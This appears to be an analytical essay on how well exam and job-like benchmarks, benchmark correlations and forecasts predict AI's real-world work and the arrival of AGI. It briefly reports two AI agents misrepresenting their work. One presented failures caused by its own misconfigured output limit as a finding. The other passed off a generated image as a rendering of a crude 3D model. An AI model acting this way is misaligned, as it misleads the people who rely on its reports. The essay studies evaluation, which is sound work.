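Jobs usually involve more than answering a question or fixing one bug. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of complete freelance projects because it was unclear how progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning would translate into economic value. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. The projects took professionals over 6,000 hours in total and were worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 each.

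One project is to make a new 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

The best AI agent had a rate of 2.5 percent in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, or about 99 of the 240 projects. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites that figure from Anthropic's comparison, along with 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

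Some of the rise came from more favourable test conditions. For the July results, the testers gave each agent a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised its work. But Fable 5 did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8 in that round, so the models must also have improved a lot.

GPT-5.2 outscored every successful human applicant on the University of Tokyo's 2026 entrance exam, yet it completed only 2.5 percent of the freelance projects. The comparison is a little unfair, because the exam doesn't cover animation or jewellery design, and most successful applicants would fail at those projects too. But they could learn to do them, and an employer who hires a graduate is partly paying for that ability to learn.

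Epoch AI's office work is closer to what exams cover. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and marked the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the criteria, but a manager would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision.

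In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. Exams seldom test for this kind of mistake, because the examiner has already set up the problem correctly.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that no model met the employee standard in a later round either. That result is partly a product of how Epoch chooses the tasks, because removing tasks once models master them will always make the models look unready. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

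Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the Remote Labor Index's projects are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could do a freelancer's entire job. The freelancer also has to find out what the client wants.

### Scores that rise together

Exam scores were still informative, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, including some that look nothing like an exam.

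Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this pattern to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the model scores 50 percent. The values are those that best fit 1,324 published scores.

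The capability estimates explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the models' time horizons (R² = 0.85). A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete at a set success rate. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, explained 75 percent on their own, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. On the combined scale, GPT-5 was 1.05 units above GPT-4, which corresponds to tasks about 48 times as long.

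Other researchers have used factor analysis, which estimates how much of the variation in many scores could come from a single underlying quantity. Kearns recounts that Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor that explained 65.6 percent of the variation in benchmark results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 percent for 156 models and ten benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90 percent for 19 models and five benchmarks. For people taking intelligence tests, the usual estimate is 40 to 60 percent. But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also found almost no correlation (0.04) between a test of short programming problems and a harder version of MMLU.

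*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, such as handling a bank's customers or working at a computer's command line. It covered 96 versions of leading models with scores on 12 benchmarks, four of them job-like. Zhu predicted each job-like score from the model's average on the other 11 benchmarks, and these averages explained 77 percent of the variation.

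That is quite a strong relationship, but the average included the other three job-like benchmarks, so the figure overstates what exams alone can predict. Zhu also did not test whether the scores predict independently assessed professional work.

When a comparison includes models from several years, benchmark scores correlate partly because newer models tend to be better at everything. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the general factor. After an adjustment for date, the factor accounted for 59.6 percent of the variation the benchmarks have in common, down from 74.5 percent, although the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall.

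### The right order and the wrong level

Ho and colleagues' formula can explain how an exam can rank models perfectly and still mislead an employer. Suppose an exam has a difficulty of 0, a job has a difficulty of 2.5, and α is 2 for both. Three imaginary models would score as follows:

| Capability C | Exam score | Share of jobs done well |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 95.3% | 11.9% |
| 2.0 | 98.2% | 26.9% |
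| 3.0 | 99.8% | 73.1% |

The models' exam scores rank them in the right order, but anyone who read 95.3 percent as a sign of readiness would be badly wrong about the first model. The scores are also almost identical, even though the third model does six times as many jobs well as the first. Someone who knew how difficult the job was could correct for this, but measuring that difficulty requires trying some models on the job.

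Even then, the correction may not hold for newer systems. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its average for four older systems matched the human evaluators' 3.3 percent. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9 percent and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8 percent, compared with 6.3 and 8.3 percent from human evaluators. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.90). One reason for the inflated rates is that checking the work takes the same skills as doing it. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, and evaluators could catch this only by opening its crude 3D model.

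The Center for AI Safety also found that the models' success rates on these projects did not fall as the projects got longer. Current models could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. So an employer can't tell from a long time horizon which projects a model can do, even though Ho and colleagues could predict time horizons well from benchmark scores.

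Real models also have different strengths that a single score doesn't show. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Hinchcliffe reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI's index, which uses the same method, put Claude Fable 5.2 at about 174 and GPT-6 Astra at about 169, with overlapping margins of error. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 completed twice as many projects as Astra. That could be because a small difference in capability matters a lot at this level of difficulty, as in the table, or because Fable 5.2 is particularly good at this kind of work. The overall index doesn't show which explanation is right. An employer choosing between the two models would learn more by giving both of them a week of its own work.

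## How accurate were the forecasts?

Anyone planning years ahead has to rely on forecasts, because they can't try future models the way an employer can try a current one. Enough exam forecasts have now reached their target dates for us to score them.

Most of the dated forecasts come from surveys. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 specialists at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on AGI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked 352 machine-learning researchers about 32 narrower milestones. Katja Grace repeated that survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 researchers.

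Other forecasters predicted benchmark scores. Steinhardt commissioned forecasts in 2021 and discussed them in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022). The Forecasting Research Institute collected more in a 2022 tournament.

In the table, a forecast is "too late" if the event happened before the forecast date, and "too early" if it happened after that date or has not happened yet. For surveys, the forecast date is the one by which respondents gave the event a 50% chance of happening.

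| Forecaster | Made | Prediction | Outcome | Error, or probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | 2005 | Average SAT score, 2015 to 2025 | By March 2023 | None |
| MITRE | 2005 | Useful SAT essay, after 2025 | By March 2023 | At least 2 years too late |
| MITRE | 2005 | College subject learned from a textbook, 2015 | Not yet shown | At least 11 years too early |
| AGI-09 specialists | 2009 | Turing test, 2040 | Depends on the rules | Not scorable |
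| Todai project | 2011 | University of Tokyo exam, 2021 | 2025, by another system | 4 years too early |
| AI researchers | 2016 | High-school history essay, 2026 | 2023 | 3 years too late |
| AI researchers | 2016 | Putnam mathematics contest, 2050 | By 2026 | About 24 years too late |
| Steinhardt's forecasters | 2021 | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| Steinhardt's forecasters | 2021 | 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022 | 67.5% | 10 points too low |
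| Bill Gates | 2022 | AP Biology, 2024 to 2025 | September 2022 | About 2 years too late |
| AI researchers | 2022 | High-school history essay, 2025 | 2023 | 2 years too late |
| Tournament | 2022 | Best score on MATH | Above most forecasts | Superforecasters 9.3%, experts 21.4% |
| Tournament | 2022 | Best score on MMLU | Above most forecasts | Superforecasters 7.2%, experts 25% |
| Tournament | 2022 | Best score on QuALITY | Above most forecasts | Superforecasters 20.1%, experts 43.5% |
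| Tournament | 2022 | Year of Olympiad gold | July 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | A problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, 2050 | November 2026 | About 24 years too late |

Some of these outcomes are judgement calls. GPT-3.5 did not meet MITRE's condition that the system run offline on one laptop, so a strict judge would choose a later date for the SAT. For the Putnam, a contest for university students, the researchers forecast when it would be feasible for a machine to match the best entrants, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. Models earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, so 2026 seems a safe latest date for the Putnam. The last row counts the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859 and was proved with AI.

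### The specialists of 2009

The AGI-09 specialists considered four milestones: the work of a third-grade pupil, the Turing test, Nobel-quality science, and superhuman intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, their median dates for the Turing test were 2020 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for 50 percent and 2075 for 90 percent. When some participants asked which version of the test to consider, the organisers suggested an hour of conversation, because a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute test. Not everyone asked, so the answers probably refer to different versions of the test.

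The third-grade milestone was ambiguous in another way. AI Impacts describes it as passing an online third-grade test, while *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes it as solving problems as well as a third-grader does. A program could meet one description without meeting the other. In 2019 Aristo came close to meeting the first, though only on multiple-choice science questions.

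The specialists agreed that superhuman intelligence would not come before the other milestones, but they disagreed about the order of the rest. Most also doubted that huge sums of money would speed progress much, because they thought it depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. That view has held up poorly, since general language models have improved largely through more computation and data, which are expensive.

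### Researchers' dates

In Grace's surveys, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves:

F(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ Gᵢ(t)

Here Gᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to the milestone arriving within t years, and n is the number of respondents. The group's forecast is the t at which F(t) reaches 0.5. For writing a history essay that would earn high marks in high school, the forecast was 9.6 years, or early 2026.

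Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, credited the same researchers with predicting the essay for 2023, the year he judged that AI managed it. Both figures come from the 2016 survey. Half the respondents chose a year for each probability, and the other half chose a probability for each year, a method that tends to produce later dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) shows in its tables that the 20 people who chose years for the essay gave a median of seven years, or 2023. Grace and colleagues had combined both halves, and the three-year error disappears if we count only the people who chose years.

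Alexander judged the 2016 survey favourably overall, counting six forecasts that were too early and six that were too late. The 2022 survey did much worse. Nine of its milestones arrived sooner than the researchers expected, some before the survey began, and none arrived later. For eight of the nine, the researchers had put the chance of such an early arrival below 10 percent. They expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although one had beaten top professionals in 2019. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

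It seems odd that researchers would get worse at forecasting as the events got closer. Alexander suggested that many of them were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the current date. Someone who always says "six years" would be right in 2016 about an event in 2022, but would be six years off if asked in 2022. His figures partly fit this explanation, since the median forecast date moved three years later over the six years between surveys, while a pure habit would have moved it six.

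Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found a similar pattern in 95 older predictions of human-level AI. Experts and non-experts both most often predicted that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

The Putnam forecast is an exception. By Alexander's figures, it moved from 2051 in the 2016 survey to 2027 in the 2022 survey, so the 2022 researchers were roughly right about the hardest exam on the list. Even in 2016, a quarter of the 18 people who gave years for this milestone thought AI had at least an even chance of reaching it within about 11 years. The median obscured this minority's more accurate forecasts, but nobody could have known then which minority to believe.

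### One model on one day

MATH consists of math contest problems without multiple-choice options. In August 2021 the best model solved 6.9 percent of them. Forecasters recruited by Steinhardt through the prediction platform Hypermind expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by June 2025. The score reached 50.3 percent by June 2022, so progress they had expected to take nearly four years took less than one.

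Almost all of the jump in the best score came from Minerva, a language model that its developers had trained further on mathematical text. They released the result on the day the question closed. If they had released it a day later, the best score at closing would have been about 7 percent, and the same forecasts would have looked slightly too optimistic. The size of the 38-point error was therefore partly luck. But the forecasters had put a score of 50 percent far outside their 90 percent range, and they were wrong to be so sure that no such jump would happen.

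Weak incentives might explain some of this, since the average payout was about $20 per question. Steinhardt paid a group with a good track record about $2,500 for a separate forecast. The June 2022 score was already near the 75th percentile of that group's forecast range for 2026.

The forecasters badly underestimated the results on the two benchmarks made of written exam questions, but they were not simply pessimistic about AI. On a video-recognition benchmark, they predicted 73.0 percent and the result was 75.3 percent. On a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate tampering, they predicted 70.4 percent and the result was 66.6 percent.

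Some forecasts were more accurate the next year. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt scored his own predictions for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6 percent, fell at the 41st percentile of his predicted range, and the MMLU result at the 66th. He judged that the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. In July 2022 their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5 percent, even though Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing models would already give 74.2 percent. Steinhardt was scoring his own forecasts, and two benchmarks are too few to rank forecasters reliably. But he had published his reasoning beforehand, so he could check that too. He had named most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

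### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, meaning generalists with strong records of prediction, and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and climate. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results.

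Superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the four AI outcomes in the table, and experts assigned 24.6 percent. QuALITY, the least surprising of the four, tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages. The same general improvement in language models raised all four results, so a forecaster who missed it in one forecast was likely to miss it in the others. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities, which gives one in 32,000, therefore overstates how surprising the results were to them.

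The superforecasters were slow to adjust their forecasts after Minerva. Steinhardt noted that in the first stage of the tournament they gave only a 5 percent chance to a MATH score above 55 percent by 2024, though Minerva had already scored nearly that high. They later raised their forecasts, and by the end of the tournament the AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80 percent.

Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, although both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extrapolated the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extrapolating the trend.

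The Forecasting Research Institute attributed the success of the simple rules partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly, and a rule that predicts more of the same does well on both. This is a good reason to start from a trend, but it doesn't show that a trend would have predicted the exam scores, and MATH had hardly any trend to extend before Minerva.

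### Errors in both directions

The tournament's participants were too optimistic about other technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times more carbon dioxide from the air than the machines actually captured. So a general distrust of new technology can't explain why the participants underestimated AI.

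Forecasts about AI have been both too optimistic and too cautious. In one report, MITRE was right about the SAT, too cautious about essays and much too optimistic about textbooks. The Todai project's target was four years too early. Researchers in 2016 gave a 90 percent chance that AI would soon beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds, but AI was still losing when Alexander wrote. From 2021 onwards, though, nearly all the errors about written exams came from underestimating how quickly AI would improve. Gates and Bryan Caplan, for example, were surprised by how soon a model earned a top grade.

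Forecasters seem to have adjusted since. In a survey for 2025, 421 people predicted scores about a year ahead, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
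| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

It is much easier to predict one year ahead than ten, and these forecasters followed AI unusually closely. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

### When a test would fall, and what that would mean

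The last two rows of that table cover AI's effects outside the tests. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, and the forecast for public concern was about three times too high. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, and Epoch AI noted that forecasters had poorer data on such effects than on benchmarks. Even so, the people who came close on FrontierMath did not foresee AI's wider effects at the time models reached that score.

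The older surveys contain a larger error of this kind. Nobody asked the researchers what excelling at mathematics would imply about a machine's other abilities, but the order of their forecasts suggests they thought such a machine would be close to doing every human task. In 2016 they expected a machine to match the best Putnam entrants in 34 years, to produce publishable mathematics routinely in 43, and to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers in 45. In 2023 they expected machines to do every task by 2047, three years before solving something like a Millennium Prize problem.

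Events have not followed that order. AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while the best agent in November 2026 still failed more than half of a set of ordinary freelance projects. Someone who interpreted the proof using the 2023 dates would have concluded that human labour was already obsolete.

These comparisons are rough, because different people forecast different milestones. Forecasts of when AI will do all human work also depend heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2016 about automating every task, the answer was 45 years, but when they asked about every occupation, it was 122. This makes the forecasts even less useful for interpreting a milestone.

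Researchers do not seem to have based their dates for human-level AI on the milestones, since the two sets of dates did not move together. Between 2016 and 2019, the expected date for a machine-written bestseller moved 25 years earlier, according to Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, while the date for human-level AI stayed close to 2060. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for the milestones moved only one year earlier on average, while the date for AI outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier.

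Forecasts of what it would mean for AI to pass a test have therefore done worse than forecasts of when AI would pass it. The errors about dates were sometimes enormous, but people could see them and adjust, as they did after Minerva. Forecasts of what a pass would mean seldom included a date or a condition that could prove them wrong.

A few people correctly judged what passing an exam would mean. One of the AGI-09 specialists thought the third-grade milestone might come first, because better language processing could pass the exam "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child". Goertzel and colleagues recorded this as one view among several about the order of the milestones. The view included no year, so it isn't in the scoring table, but it describes Aristo's success ten years later quite well.

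## Why did passing exams not settle whether AGI had arrived?

A few forecasters did write down in advance what would count. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus for a date and listed the resolution criteria, meaning the conditions that would settle the question. A single system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

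- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
- score at least 90 percent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, or similar problems, on which people also score at least 90 percent
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of an SAT from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
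- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

The system that solves an SAT problem should also be able to explain its reasoning and report on its progress in the game, so developers can't meet the conditions by joining four separate programs together.

The Metaculus question was still open in June 2026, when about 1,700 forecasters gave a median resolution date of 23 June 2028 and a 25 percent chance that it would resolve by 11 November 2026. The expected date had been about two years away since at least March 2023, when *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) drew attention to the forecast.

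| Forecast | Median date | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Leong, March 2023 | 2025 | A little over 2 years |
| Metaculus, December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 2 years |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| Anthony's page, October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 2 years |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 2 years |

Between December 2024 and June 2026, the forecast date for AGI moved 18 months later. In that time, general models reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad and outscored every successful applicant on the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. Better exam results evidently weren't enough to bring the date closer, and the other conditions may explain why.

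The Winograd condition was probably the easiest to meet. A language model had scored above 90 percent on the original schemas two months before the question opened, which may be why the question requires a robust version.

The Turing test is harder to judge. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes an experiment in which people chatted with a model and a person and had to pick the person. They picked GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time. But those conversations lasted only five minutes, and Metaculus's administrators interpreted the Loebner condition as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this made it the hardest of the four conditions. A judge could expose most commercial models by asking how to make a chemical weapon, because they would reply with a lecture. Passing might require a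 system built specially to fool judges, which few companies have a reason to make. The contest has lapsed, and Metaculus's question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* closed as "ambiguous".

*Montezuma's Revenge* is difficult for machines because a player must make many correct moves before scoring any points, so trial and error gives little guidance. One bettor on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market about the same question, bet "no" because of the game and the requirement for a single system. Some indirect evidence suggests that current models could meet the game condition. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system explores unfamiliar environments without instructions, and 99.9 percent when the test setup preserved its reasoning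 between requests. However, those environments are not Atari games, and the condition specifically requires *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### Fewer than ten SAT exams

GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT math section in 2023, above the question's 75th-percentile mark of about 600. The remaining obstacle is the clause about training data.

That clause made sense in 2020. It allowed training on other mathematics problems but excluded a program trained on many past papers, as a purpose-built exam program might be. It relied on developers knowing which exams they were using. But developers of general language models collect much of the web, where SAT papers and worked solutions are easy to find. Bettors on Manifold pointed out that all the models had been trained on SAT questions and that nobody was going to remove those questions to meet Metaculus's criteria.

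A company checking its training data for exams would first have to decide whether to count an exam paper whose questions are scattered across dozens of forum threads. It would then have to search trillions of tokens for copies and paraphrases, and the usual filters miss most paraphrases. If it found ten exams, it would have to remove some and train the model again. Unless it published its training data, outsiders would still have to trust its result.

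Testers usually avoid contamination by using a new exam, but the condition requires an SAT from about 2015 to 2020, and those papers have had years to spread online. Under a strict reading, the perfect mathematics score that Claude Opus 5.5 earned on South Korea's new exam in November 2026 does not count, even though it is much better evidence of mathematical ability than a score on an old SAT would be.

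### The title and the fine print

Leong called the four conditions "weak AGI" in the title of the post and wondered whether the forecast might be a fire alarm. PauseAI's *Timelines to AGI* likewise reports that Metaculus gives a 50 percent chance of weak AGI by 2027, without listing the conditions. Critics complain that readers think such forecasts are about a machine that could do most people's jobs, when the conditions involve holding a conversation, interpreting pronouns, taking a maths exam and playing a video game.

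The mismatch can mislead in either direction. All four tasks are short, so a system could pass them and still be unable to sustain a week-long project. A system could also do most office work while the question stayed open because its training data contained too many SAT papers. Some forecasters may also be answering the question's title rather than its resolution criteria. A reader who sees "2028" therefore can't tell how much of the wait is for better AI and how much is for someone to run the tests and certify the results.

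Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accuses prediction markets and Metaculus of constantly "gaming resolution criteria". That seems too harsh in this case. The SAT clause went wrong without anyone needing to game it, because researchers started building AI in a different way.

### A harder question with an easier exam

Metaculus has a separate question about the first "general" AI system, rather than the first "weakly general" one. Longterm Wiki reproduces its Turing test, which lasts two hours, allows text, images and audio, and instructs judges to ask questions that favour the human participants. The full conditions, which appear in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also require the system to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions and solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try.

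Its exam is MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The system has to average at least 90 percent, about what Hendrycks and colleagues estimated experts would score, and score at least 75 percent in every subject. The subject minimum prevents a system from making up for very poor scores in law with excellent scores in physics, a risk that MITRE had raised about the sections of the SAT.

The MMLU condition does not limit what the model may have seen. This makes it much easier to certify than Anthony's SAT condition, which guards against contamination so strictly that hardly anyone can show they have met it. But meeting the MMLU condition is weaker evidence, because the test's questions came from free websites and have been public since 2020.

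The forecast for the harder question has been steadier. In March 2023 it was about 2033. Longterm Wiki recorded a median of April 2033 in February 2026 and September 2032 a few weeks later. Even a system that met all these conditions might not convince people. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76 percent chance that the market's creator would not call such a system AGI, though the market was tiny and depended on that one person's opinion.

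The question can close through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the conditions, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. An announcement that AGI has arrived would not be enough. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. As AGI Society noted, neither specified a definition or a test.

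### The case that AGI is already here

Four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They started from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.

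Chen and colleagues relied on accumulated evidence instead of one decisive test. Johnson, writing for the university, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The next includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues held that leading models had reached the lower two, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much less evidence. No person can do everything, people confidently misremember things, and hardly anyone makes a revolutionary discovery, so they thought critics applied a double standard when they faulted a machine for the same limits.

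The best agent in November 2026 failed more than half of a set of freelance projects, but so would most people, since few can both animate a video and design a ring. This comparison is a strong reply to anyone who expects AGI to be perfect.

Chen and colleagues are less convincing on the complaint that models need far more data than children do. They replied that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but learning something new is also a cognitive task. GPT-5 did far worse on the invented language Camlang than a linguistics student who had the same two books. That difference would matter to an employer with an unfamiliar product, and a definition of AGI that covers almost everything people can do with their minds should account for it.

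Philosophers raised other problems in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues measure machines against humans in their definition, yet dismiss the demand for physical abilities as a bias towards humans. They could answer that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task, but they would then have to explain which human abilities count and why.

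Tim Maudlin rejected the inference from behaviour to intelligence. In principle, a table listing a reply to every possible conversation could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. It would be larger than the visible universe, so it tells us little about how actual models work, but it does show that behaviour alone can't guarantee intelligence. Maudlin's other argument applies more directly to exams. A glance is normally enough to recognise fruit in a grocery store, but not if you know that people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, knowing that engineers trained a machine on human writing should affect what we infer from its answers. Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines as we judge other people, by what they do, so the disagreement is about whether passing an exam means the same thing for a machine as for a person.

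*Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question itself and to the *Nature* article's slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The slip matters because many people use "AGI" for a system that could replace most workers, and a model could be intelligent in Chen and colleagues' sense without being able to replace them.

### Who moved the goalposts?

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. Chen and colleagues think critics keep raising the standard for machines. Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro replied to them in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. According to *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro argued that general intelligence originally meant robustness, generalisation and reliability, and that people announcing AGI had replaced these with success on benchmarks.

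Changing a test can be legitimate. Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, argued that it makes no sense in science to fix one benchmark for a question permanently, because researchers need more sensitive tests as they learn more. But someone determined never to credit a machine with intelligence could give the same reason for rejecting every test it passes.

One way to tell these apart is to check whether anyone gave the reason for discounting the test before a machine passed it. If someone did, the reason can't have been invented to explain away the pass.

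| Reason for discounting a pass | When someone gave it | When machines passed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows what a machine's SAT score predicts | MITRE, 2005 | SAT, by 2023 |
| A machine could be a collection of special-purpose routines | Legg and Hutter, 2007 | School science questions, 2019 |
| Clever techniques could solve pronoun problems without understanding | Hofstadter, 2011 | Winograd schemas, 2019 |
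| Exams leave out what everyone knows | Davis, 2014 | School science questions, 2019 |
| Unlimited training can buy skill without general ability | Chollet, 2019 | Bar exam and SAT, by 2023 |
| Patients leave out facts that exam questions supply | Bean and colleagues, after a 2024 experiment | Medical exam questions, by 2023 |

Most of the main objections to exams were therefore on record years before AI systems passed them. The last one came afterwards, but a randomised experiment supported it. A late objection can be good if it rests on new evidence and would have counted against the test whatever the machine had scored. An early objection can also hold up poorly, as Marcus and Davis's 2019 prediction about deep learning and reading did.

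The demand for revolutionary discoveries looks more like a moved goalpost. The AGI-09 specialists had listed Nobel-quality science as a separate milestone, and most people could never do science of that quality.

People who say that AGI has arrived should likewise have to point to a standard that someone called sufficient before machines met it. School exams aren't such a standard. Bringsjord and Schimanski required success on every validated test of intelligence, and in Anthony's question SAT mathematics is one of four conditions for a system that is only "weakly" general. Turing's test is a better candidate, because many people accepted it as sufficient. Maudlin can reject it without changing his standard, since philosophers raised the look-up table objection long before any model passed. Someone who accepted the test until GPT-4.5 passed it needs a different reason for rejecting it.

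Judges in the San Diego experiment picked GPT-4o as the human 21 percent of the time and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time. GPT-4o can answer graduate-level questions, while ELIZA mostly turns the user's words back into questions. A test that scores them about equally probably measures how human a conversation feels more than how much the machine can do.

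## How should milestones for AGI forecasts be chosen?

A milestone is useful to a forecaster only if reaching it should change what they believe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AGI is near, meaning within five years. They choose an exam that a system would have a 95 percent chance of passing if AGI were near. How far a pass should raise their 10 percent depends on a second number, q, the chance that a system would pass even if AGI were not near. Bayes' rule gives

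P(near | pass) = (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + q × 0.90)

| q | Chance that AGI is near after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 35% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 17% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 12% | 2.7% |

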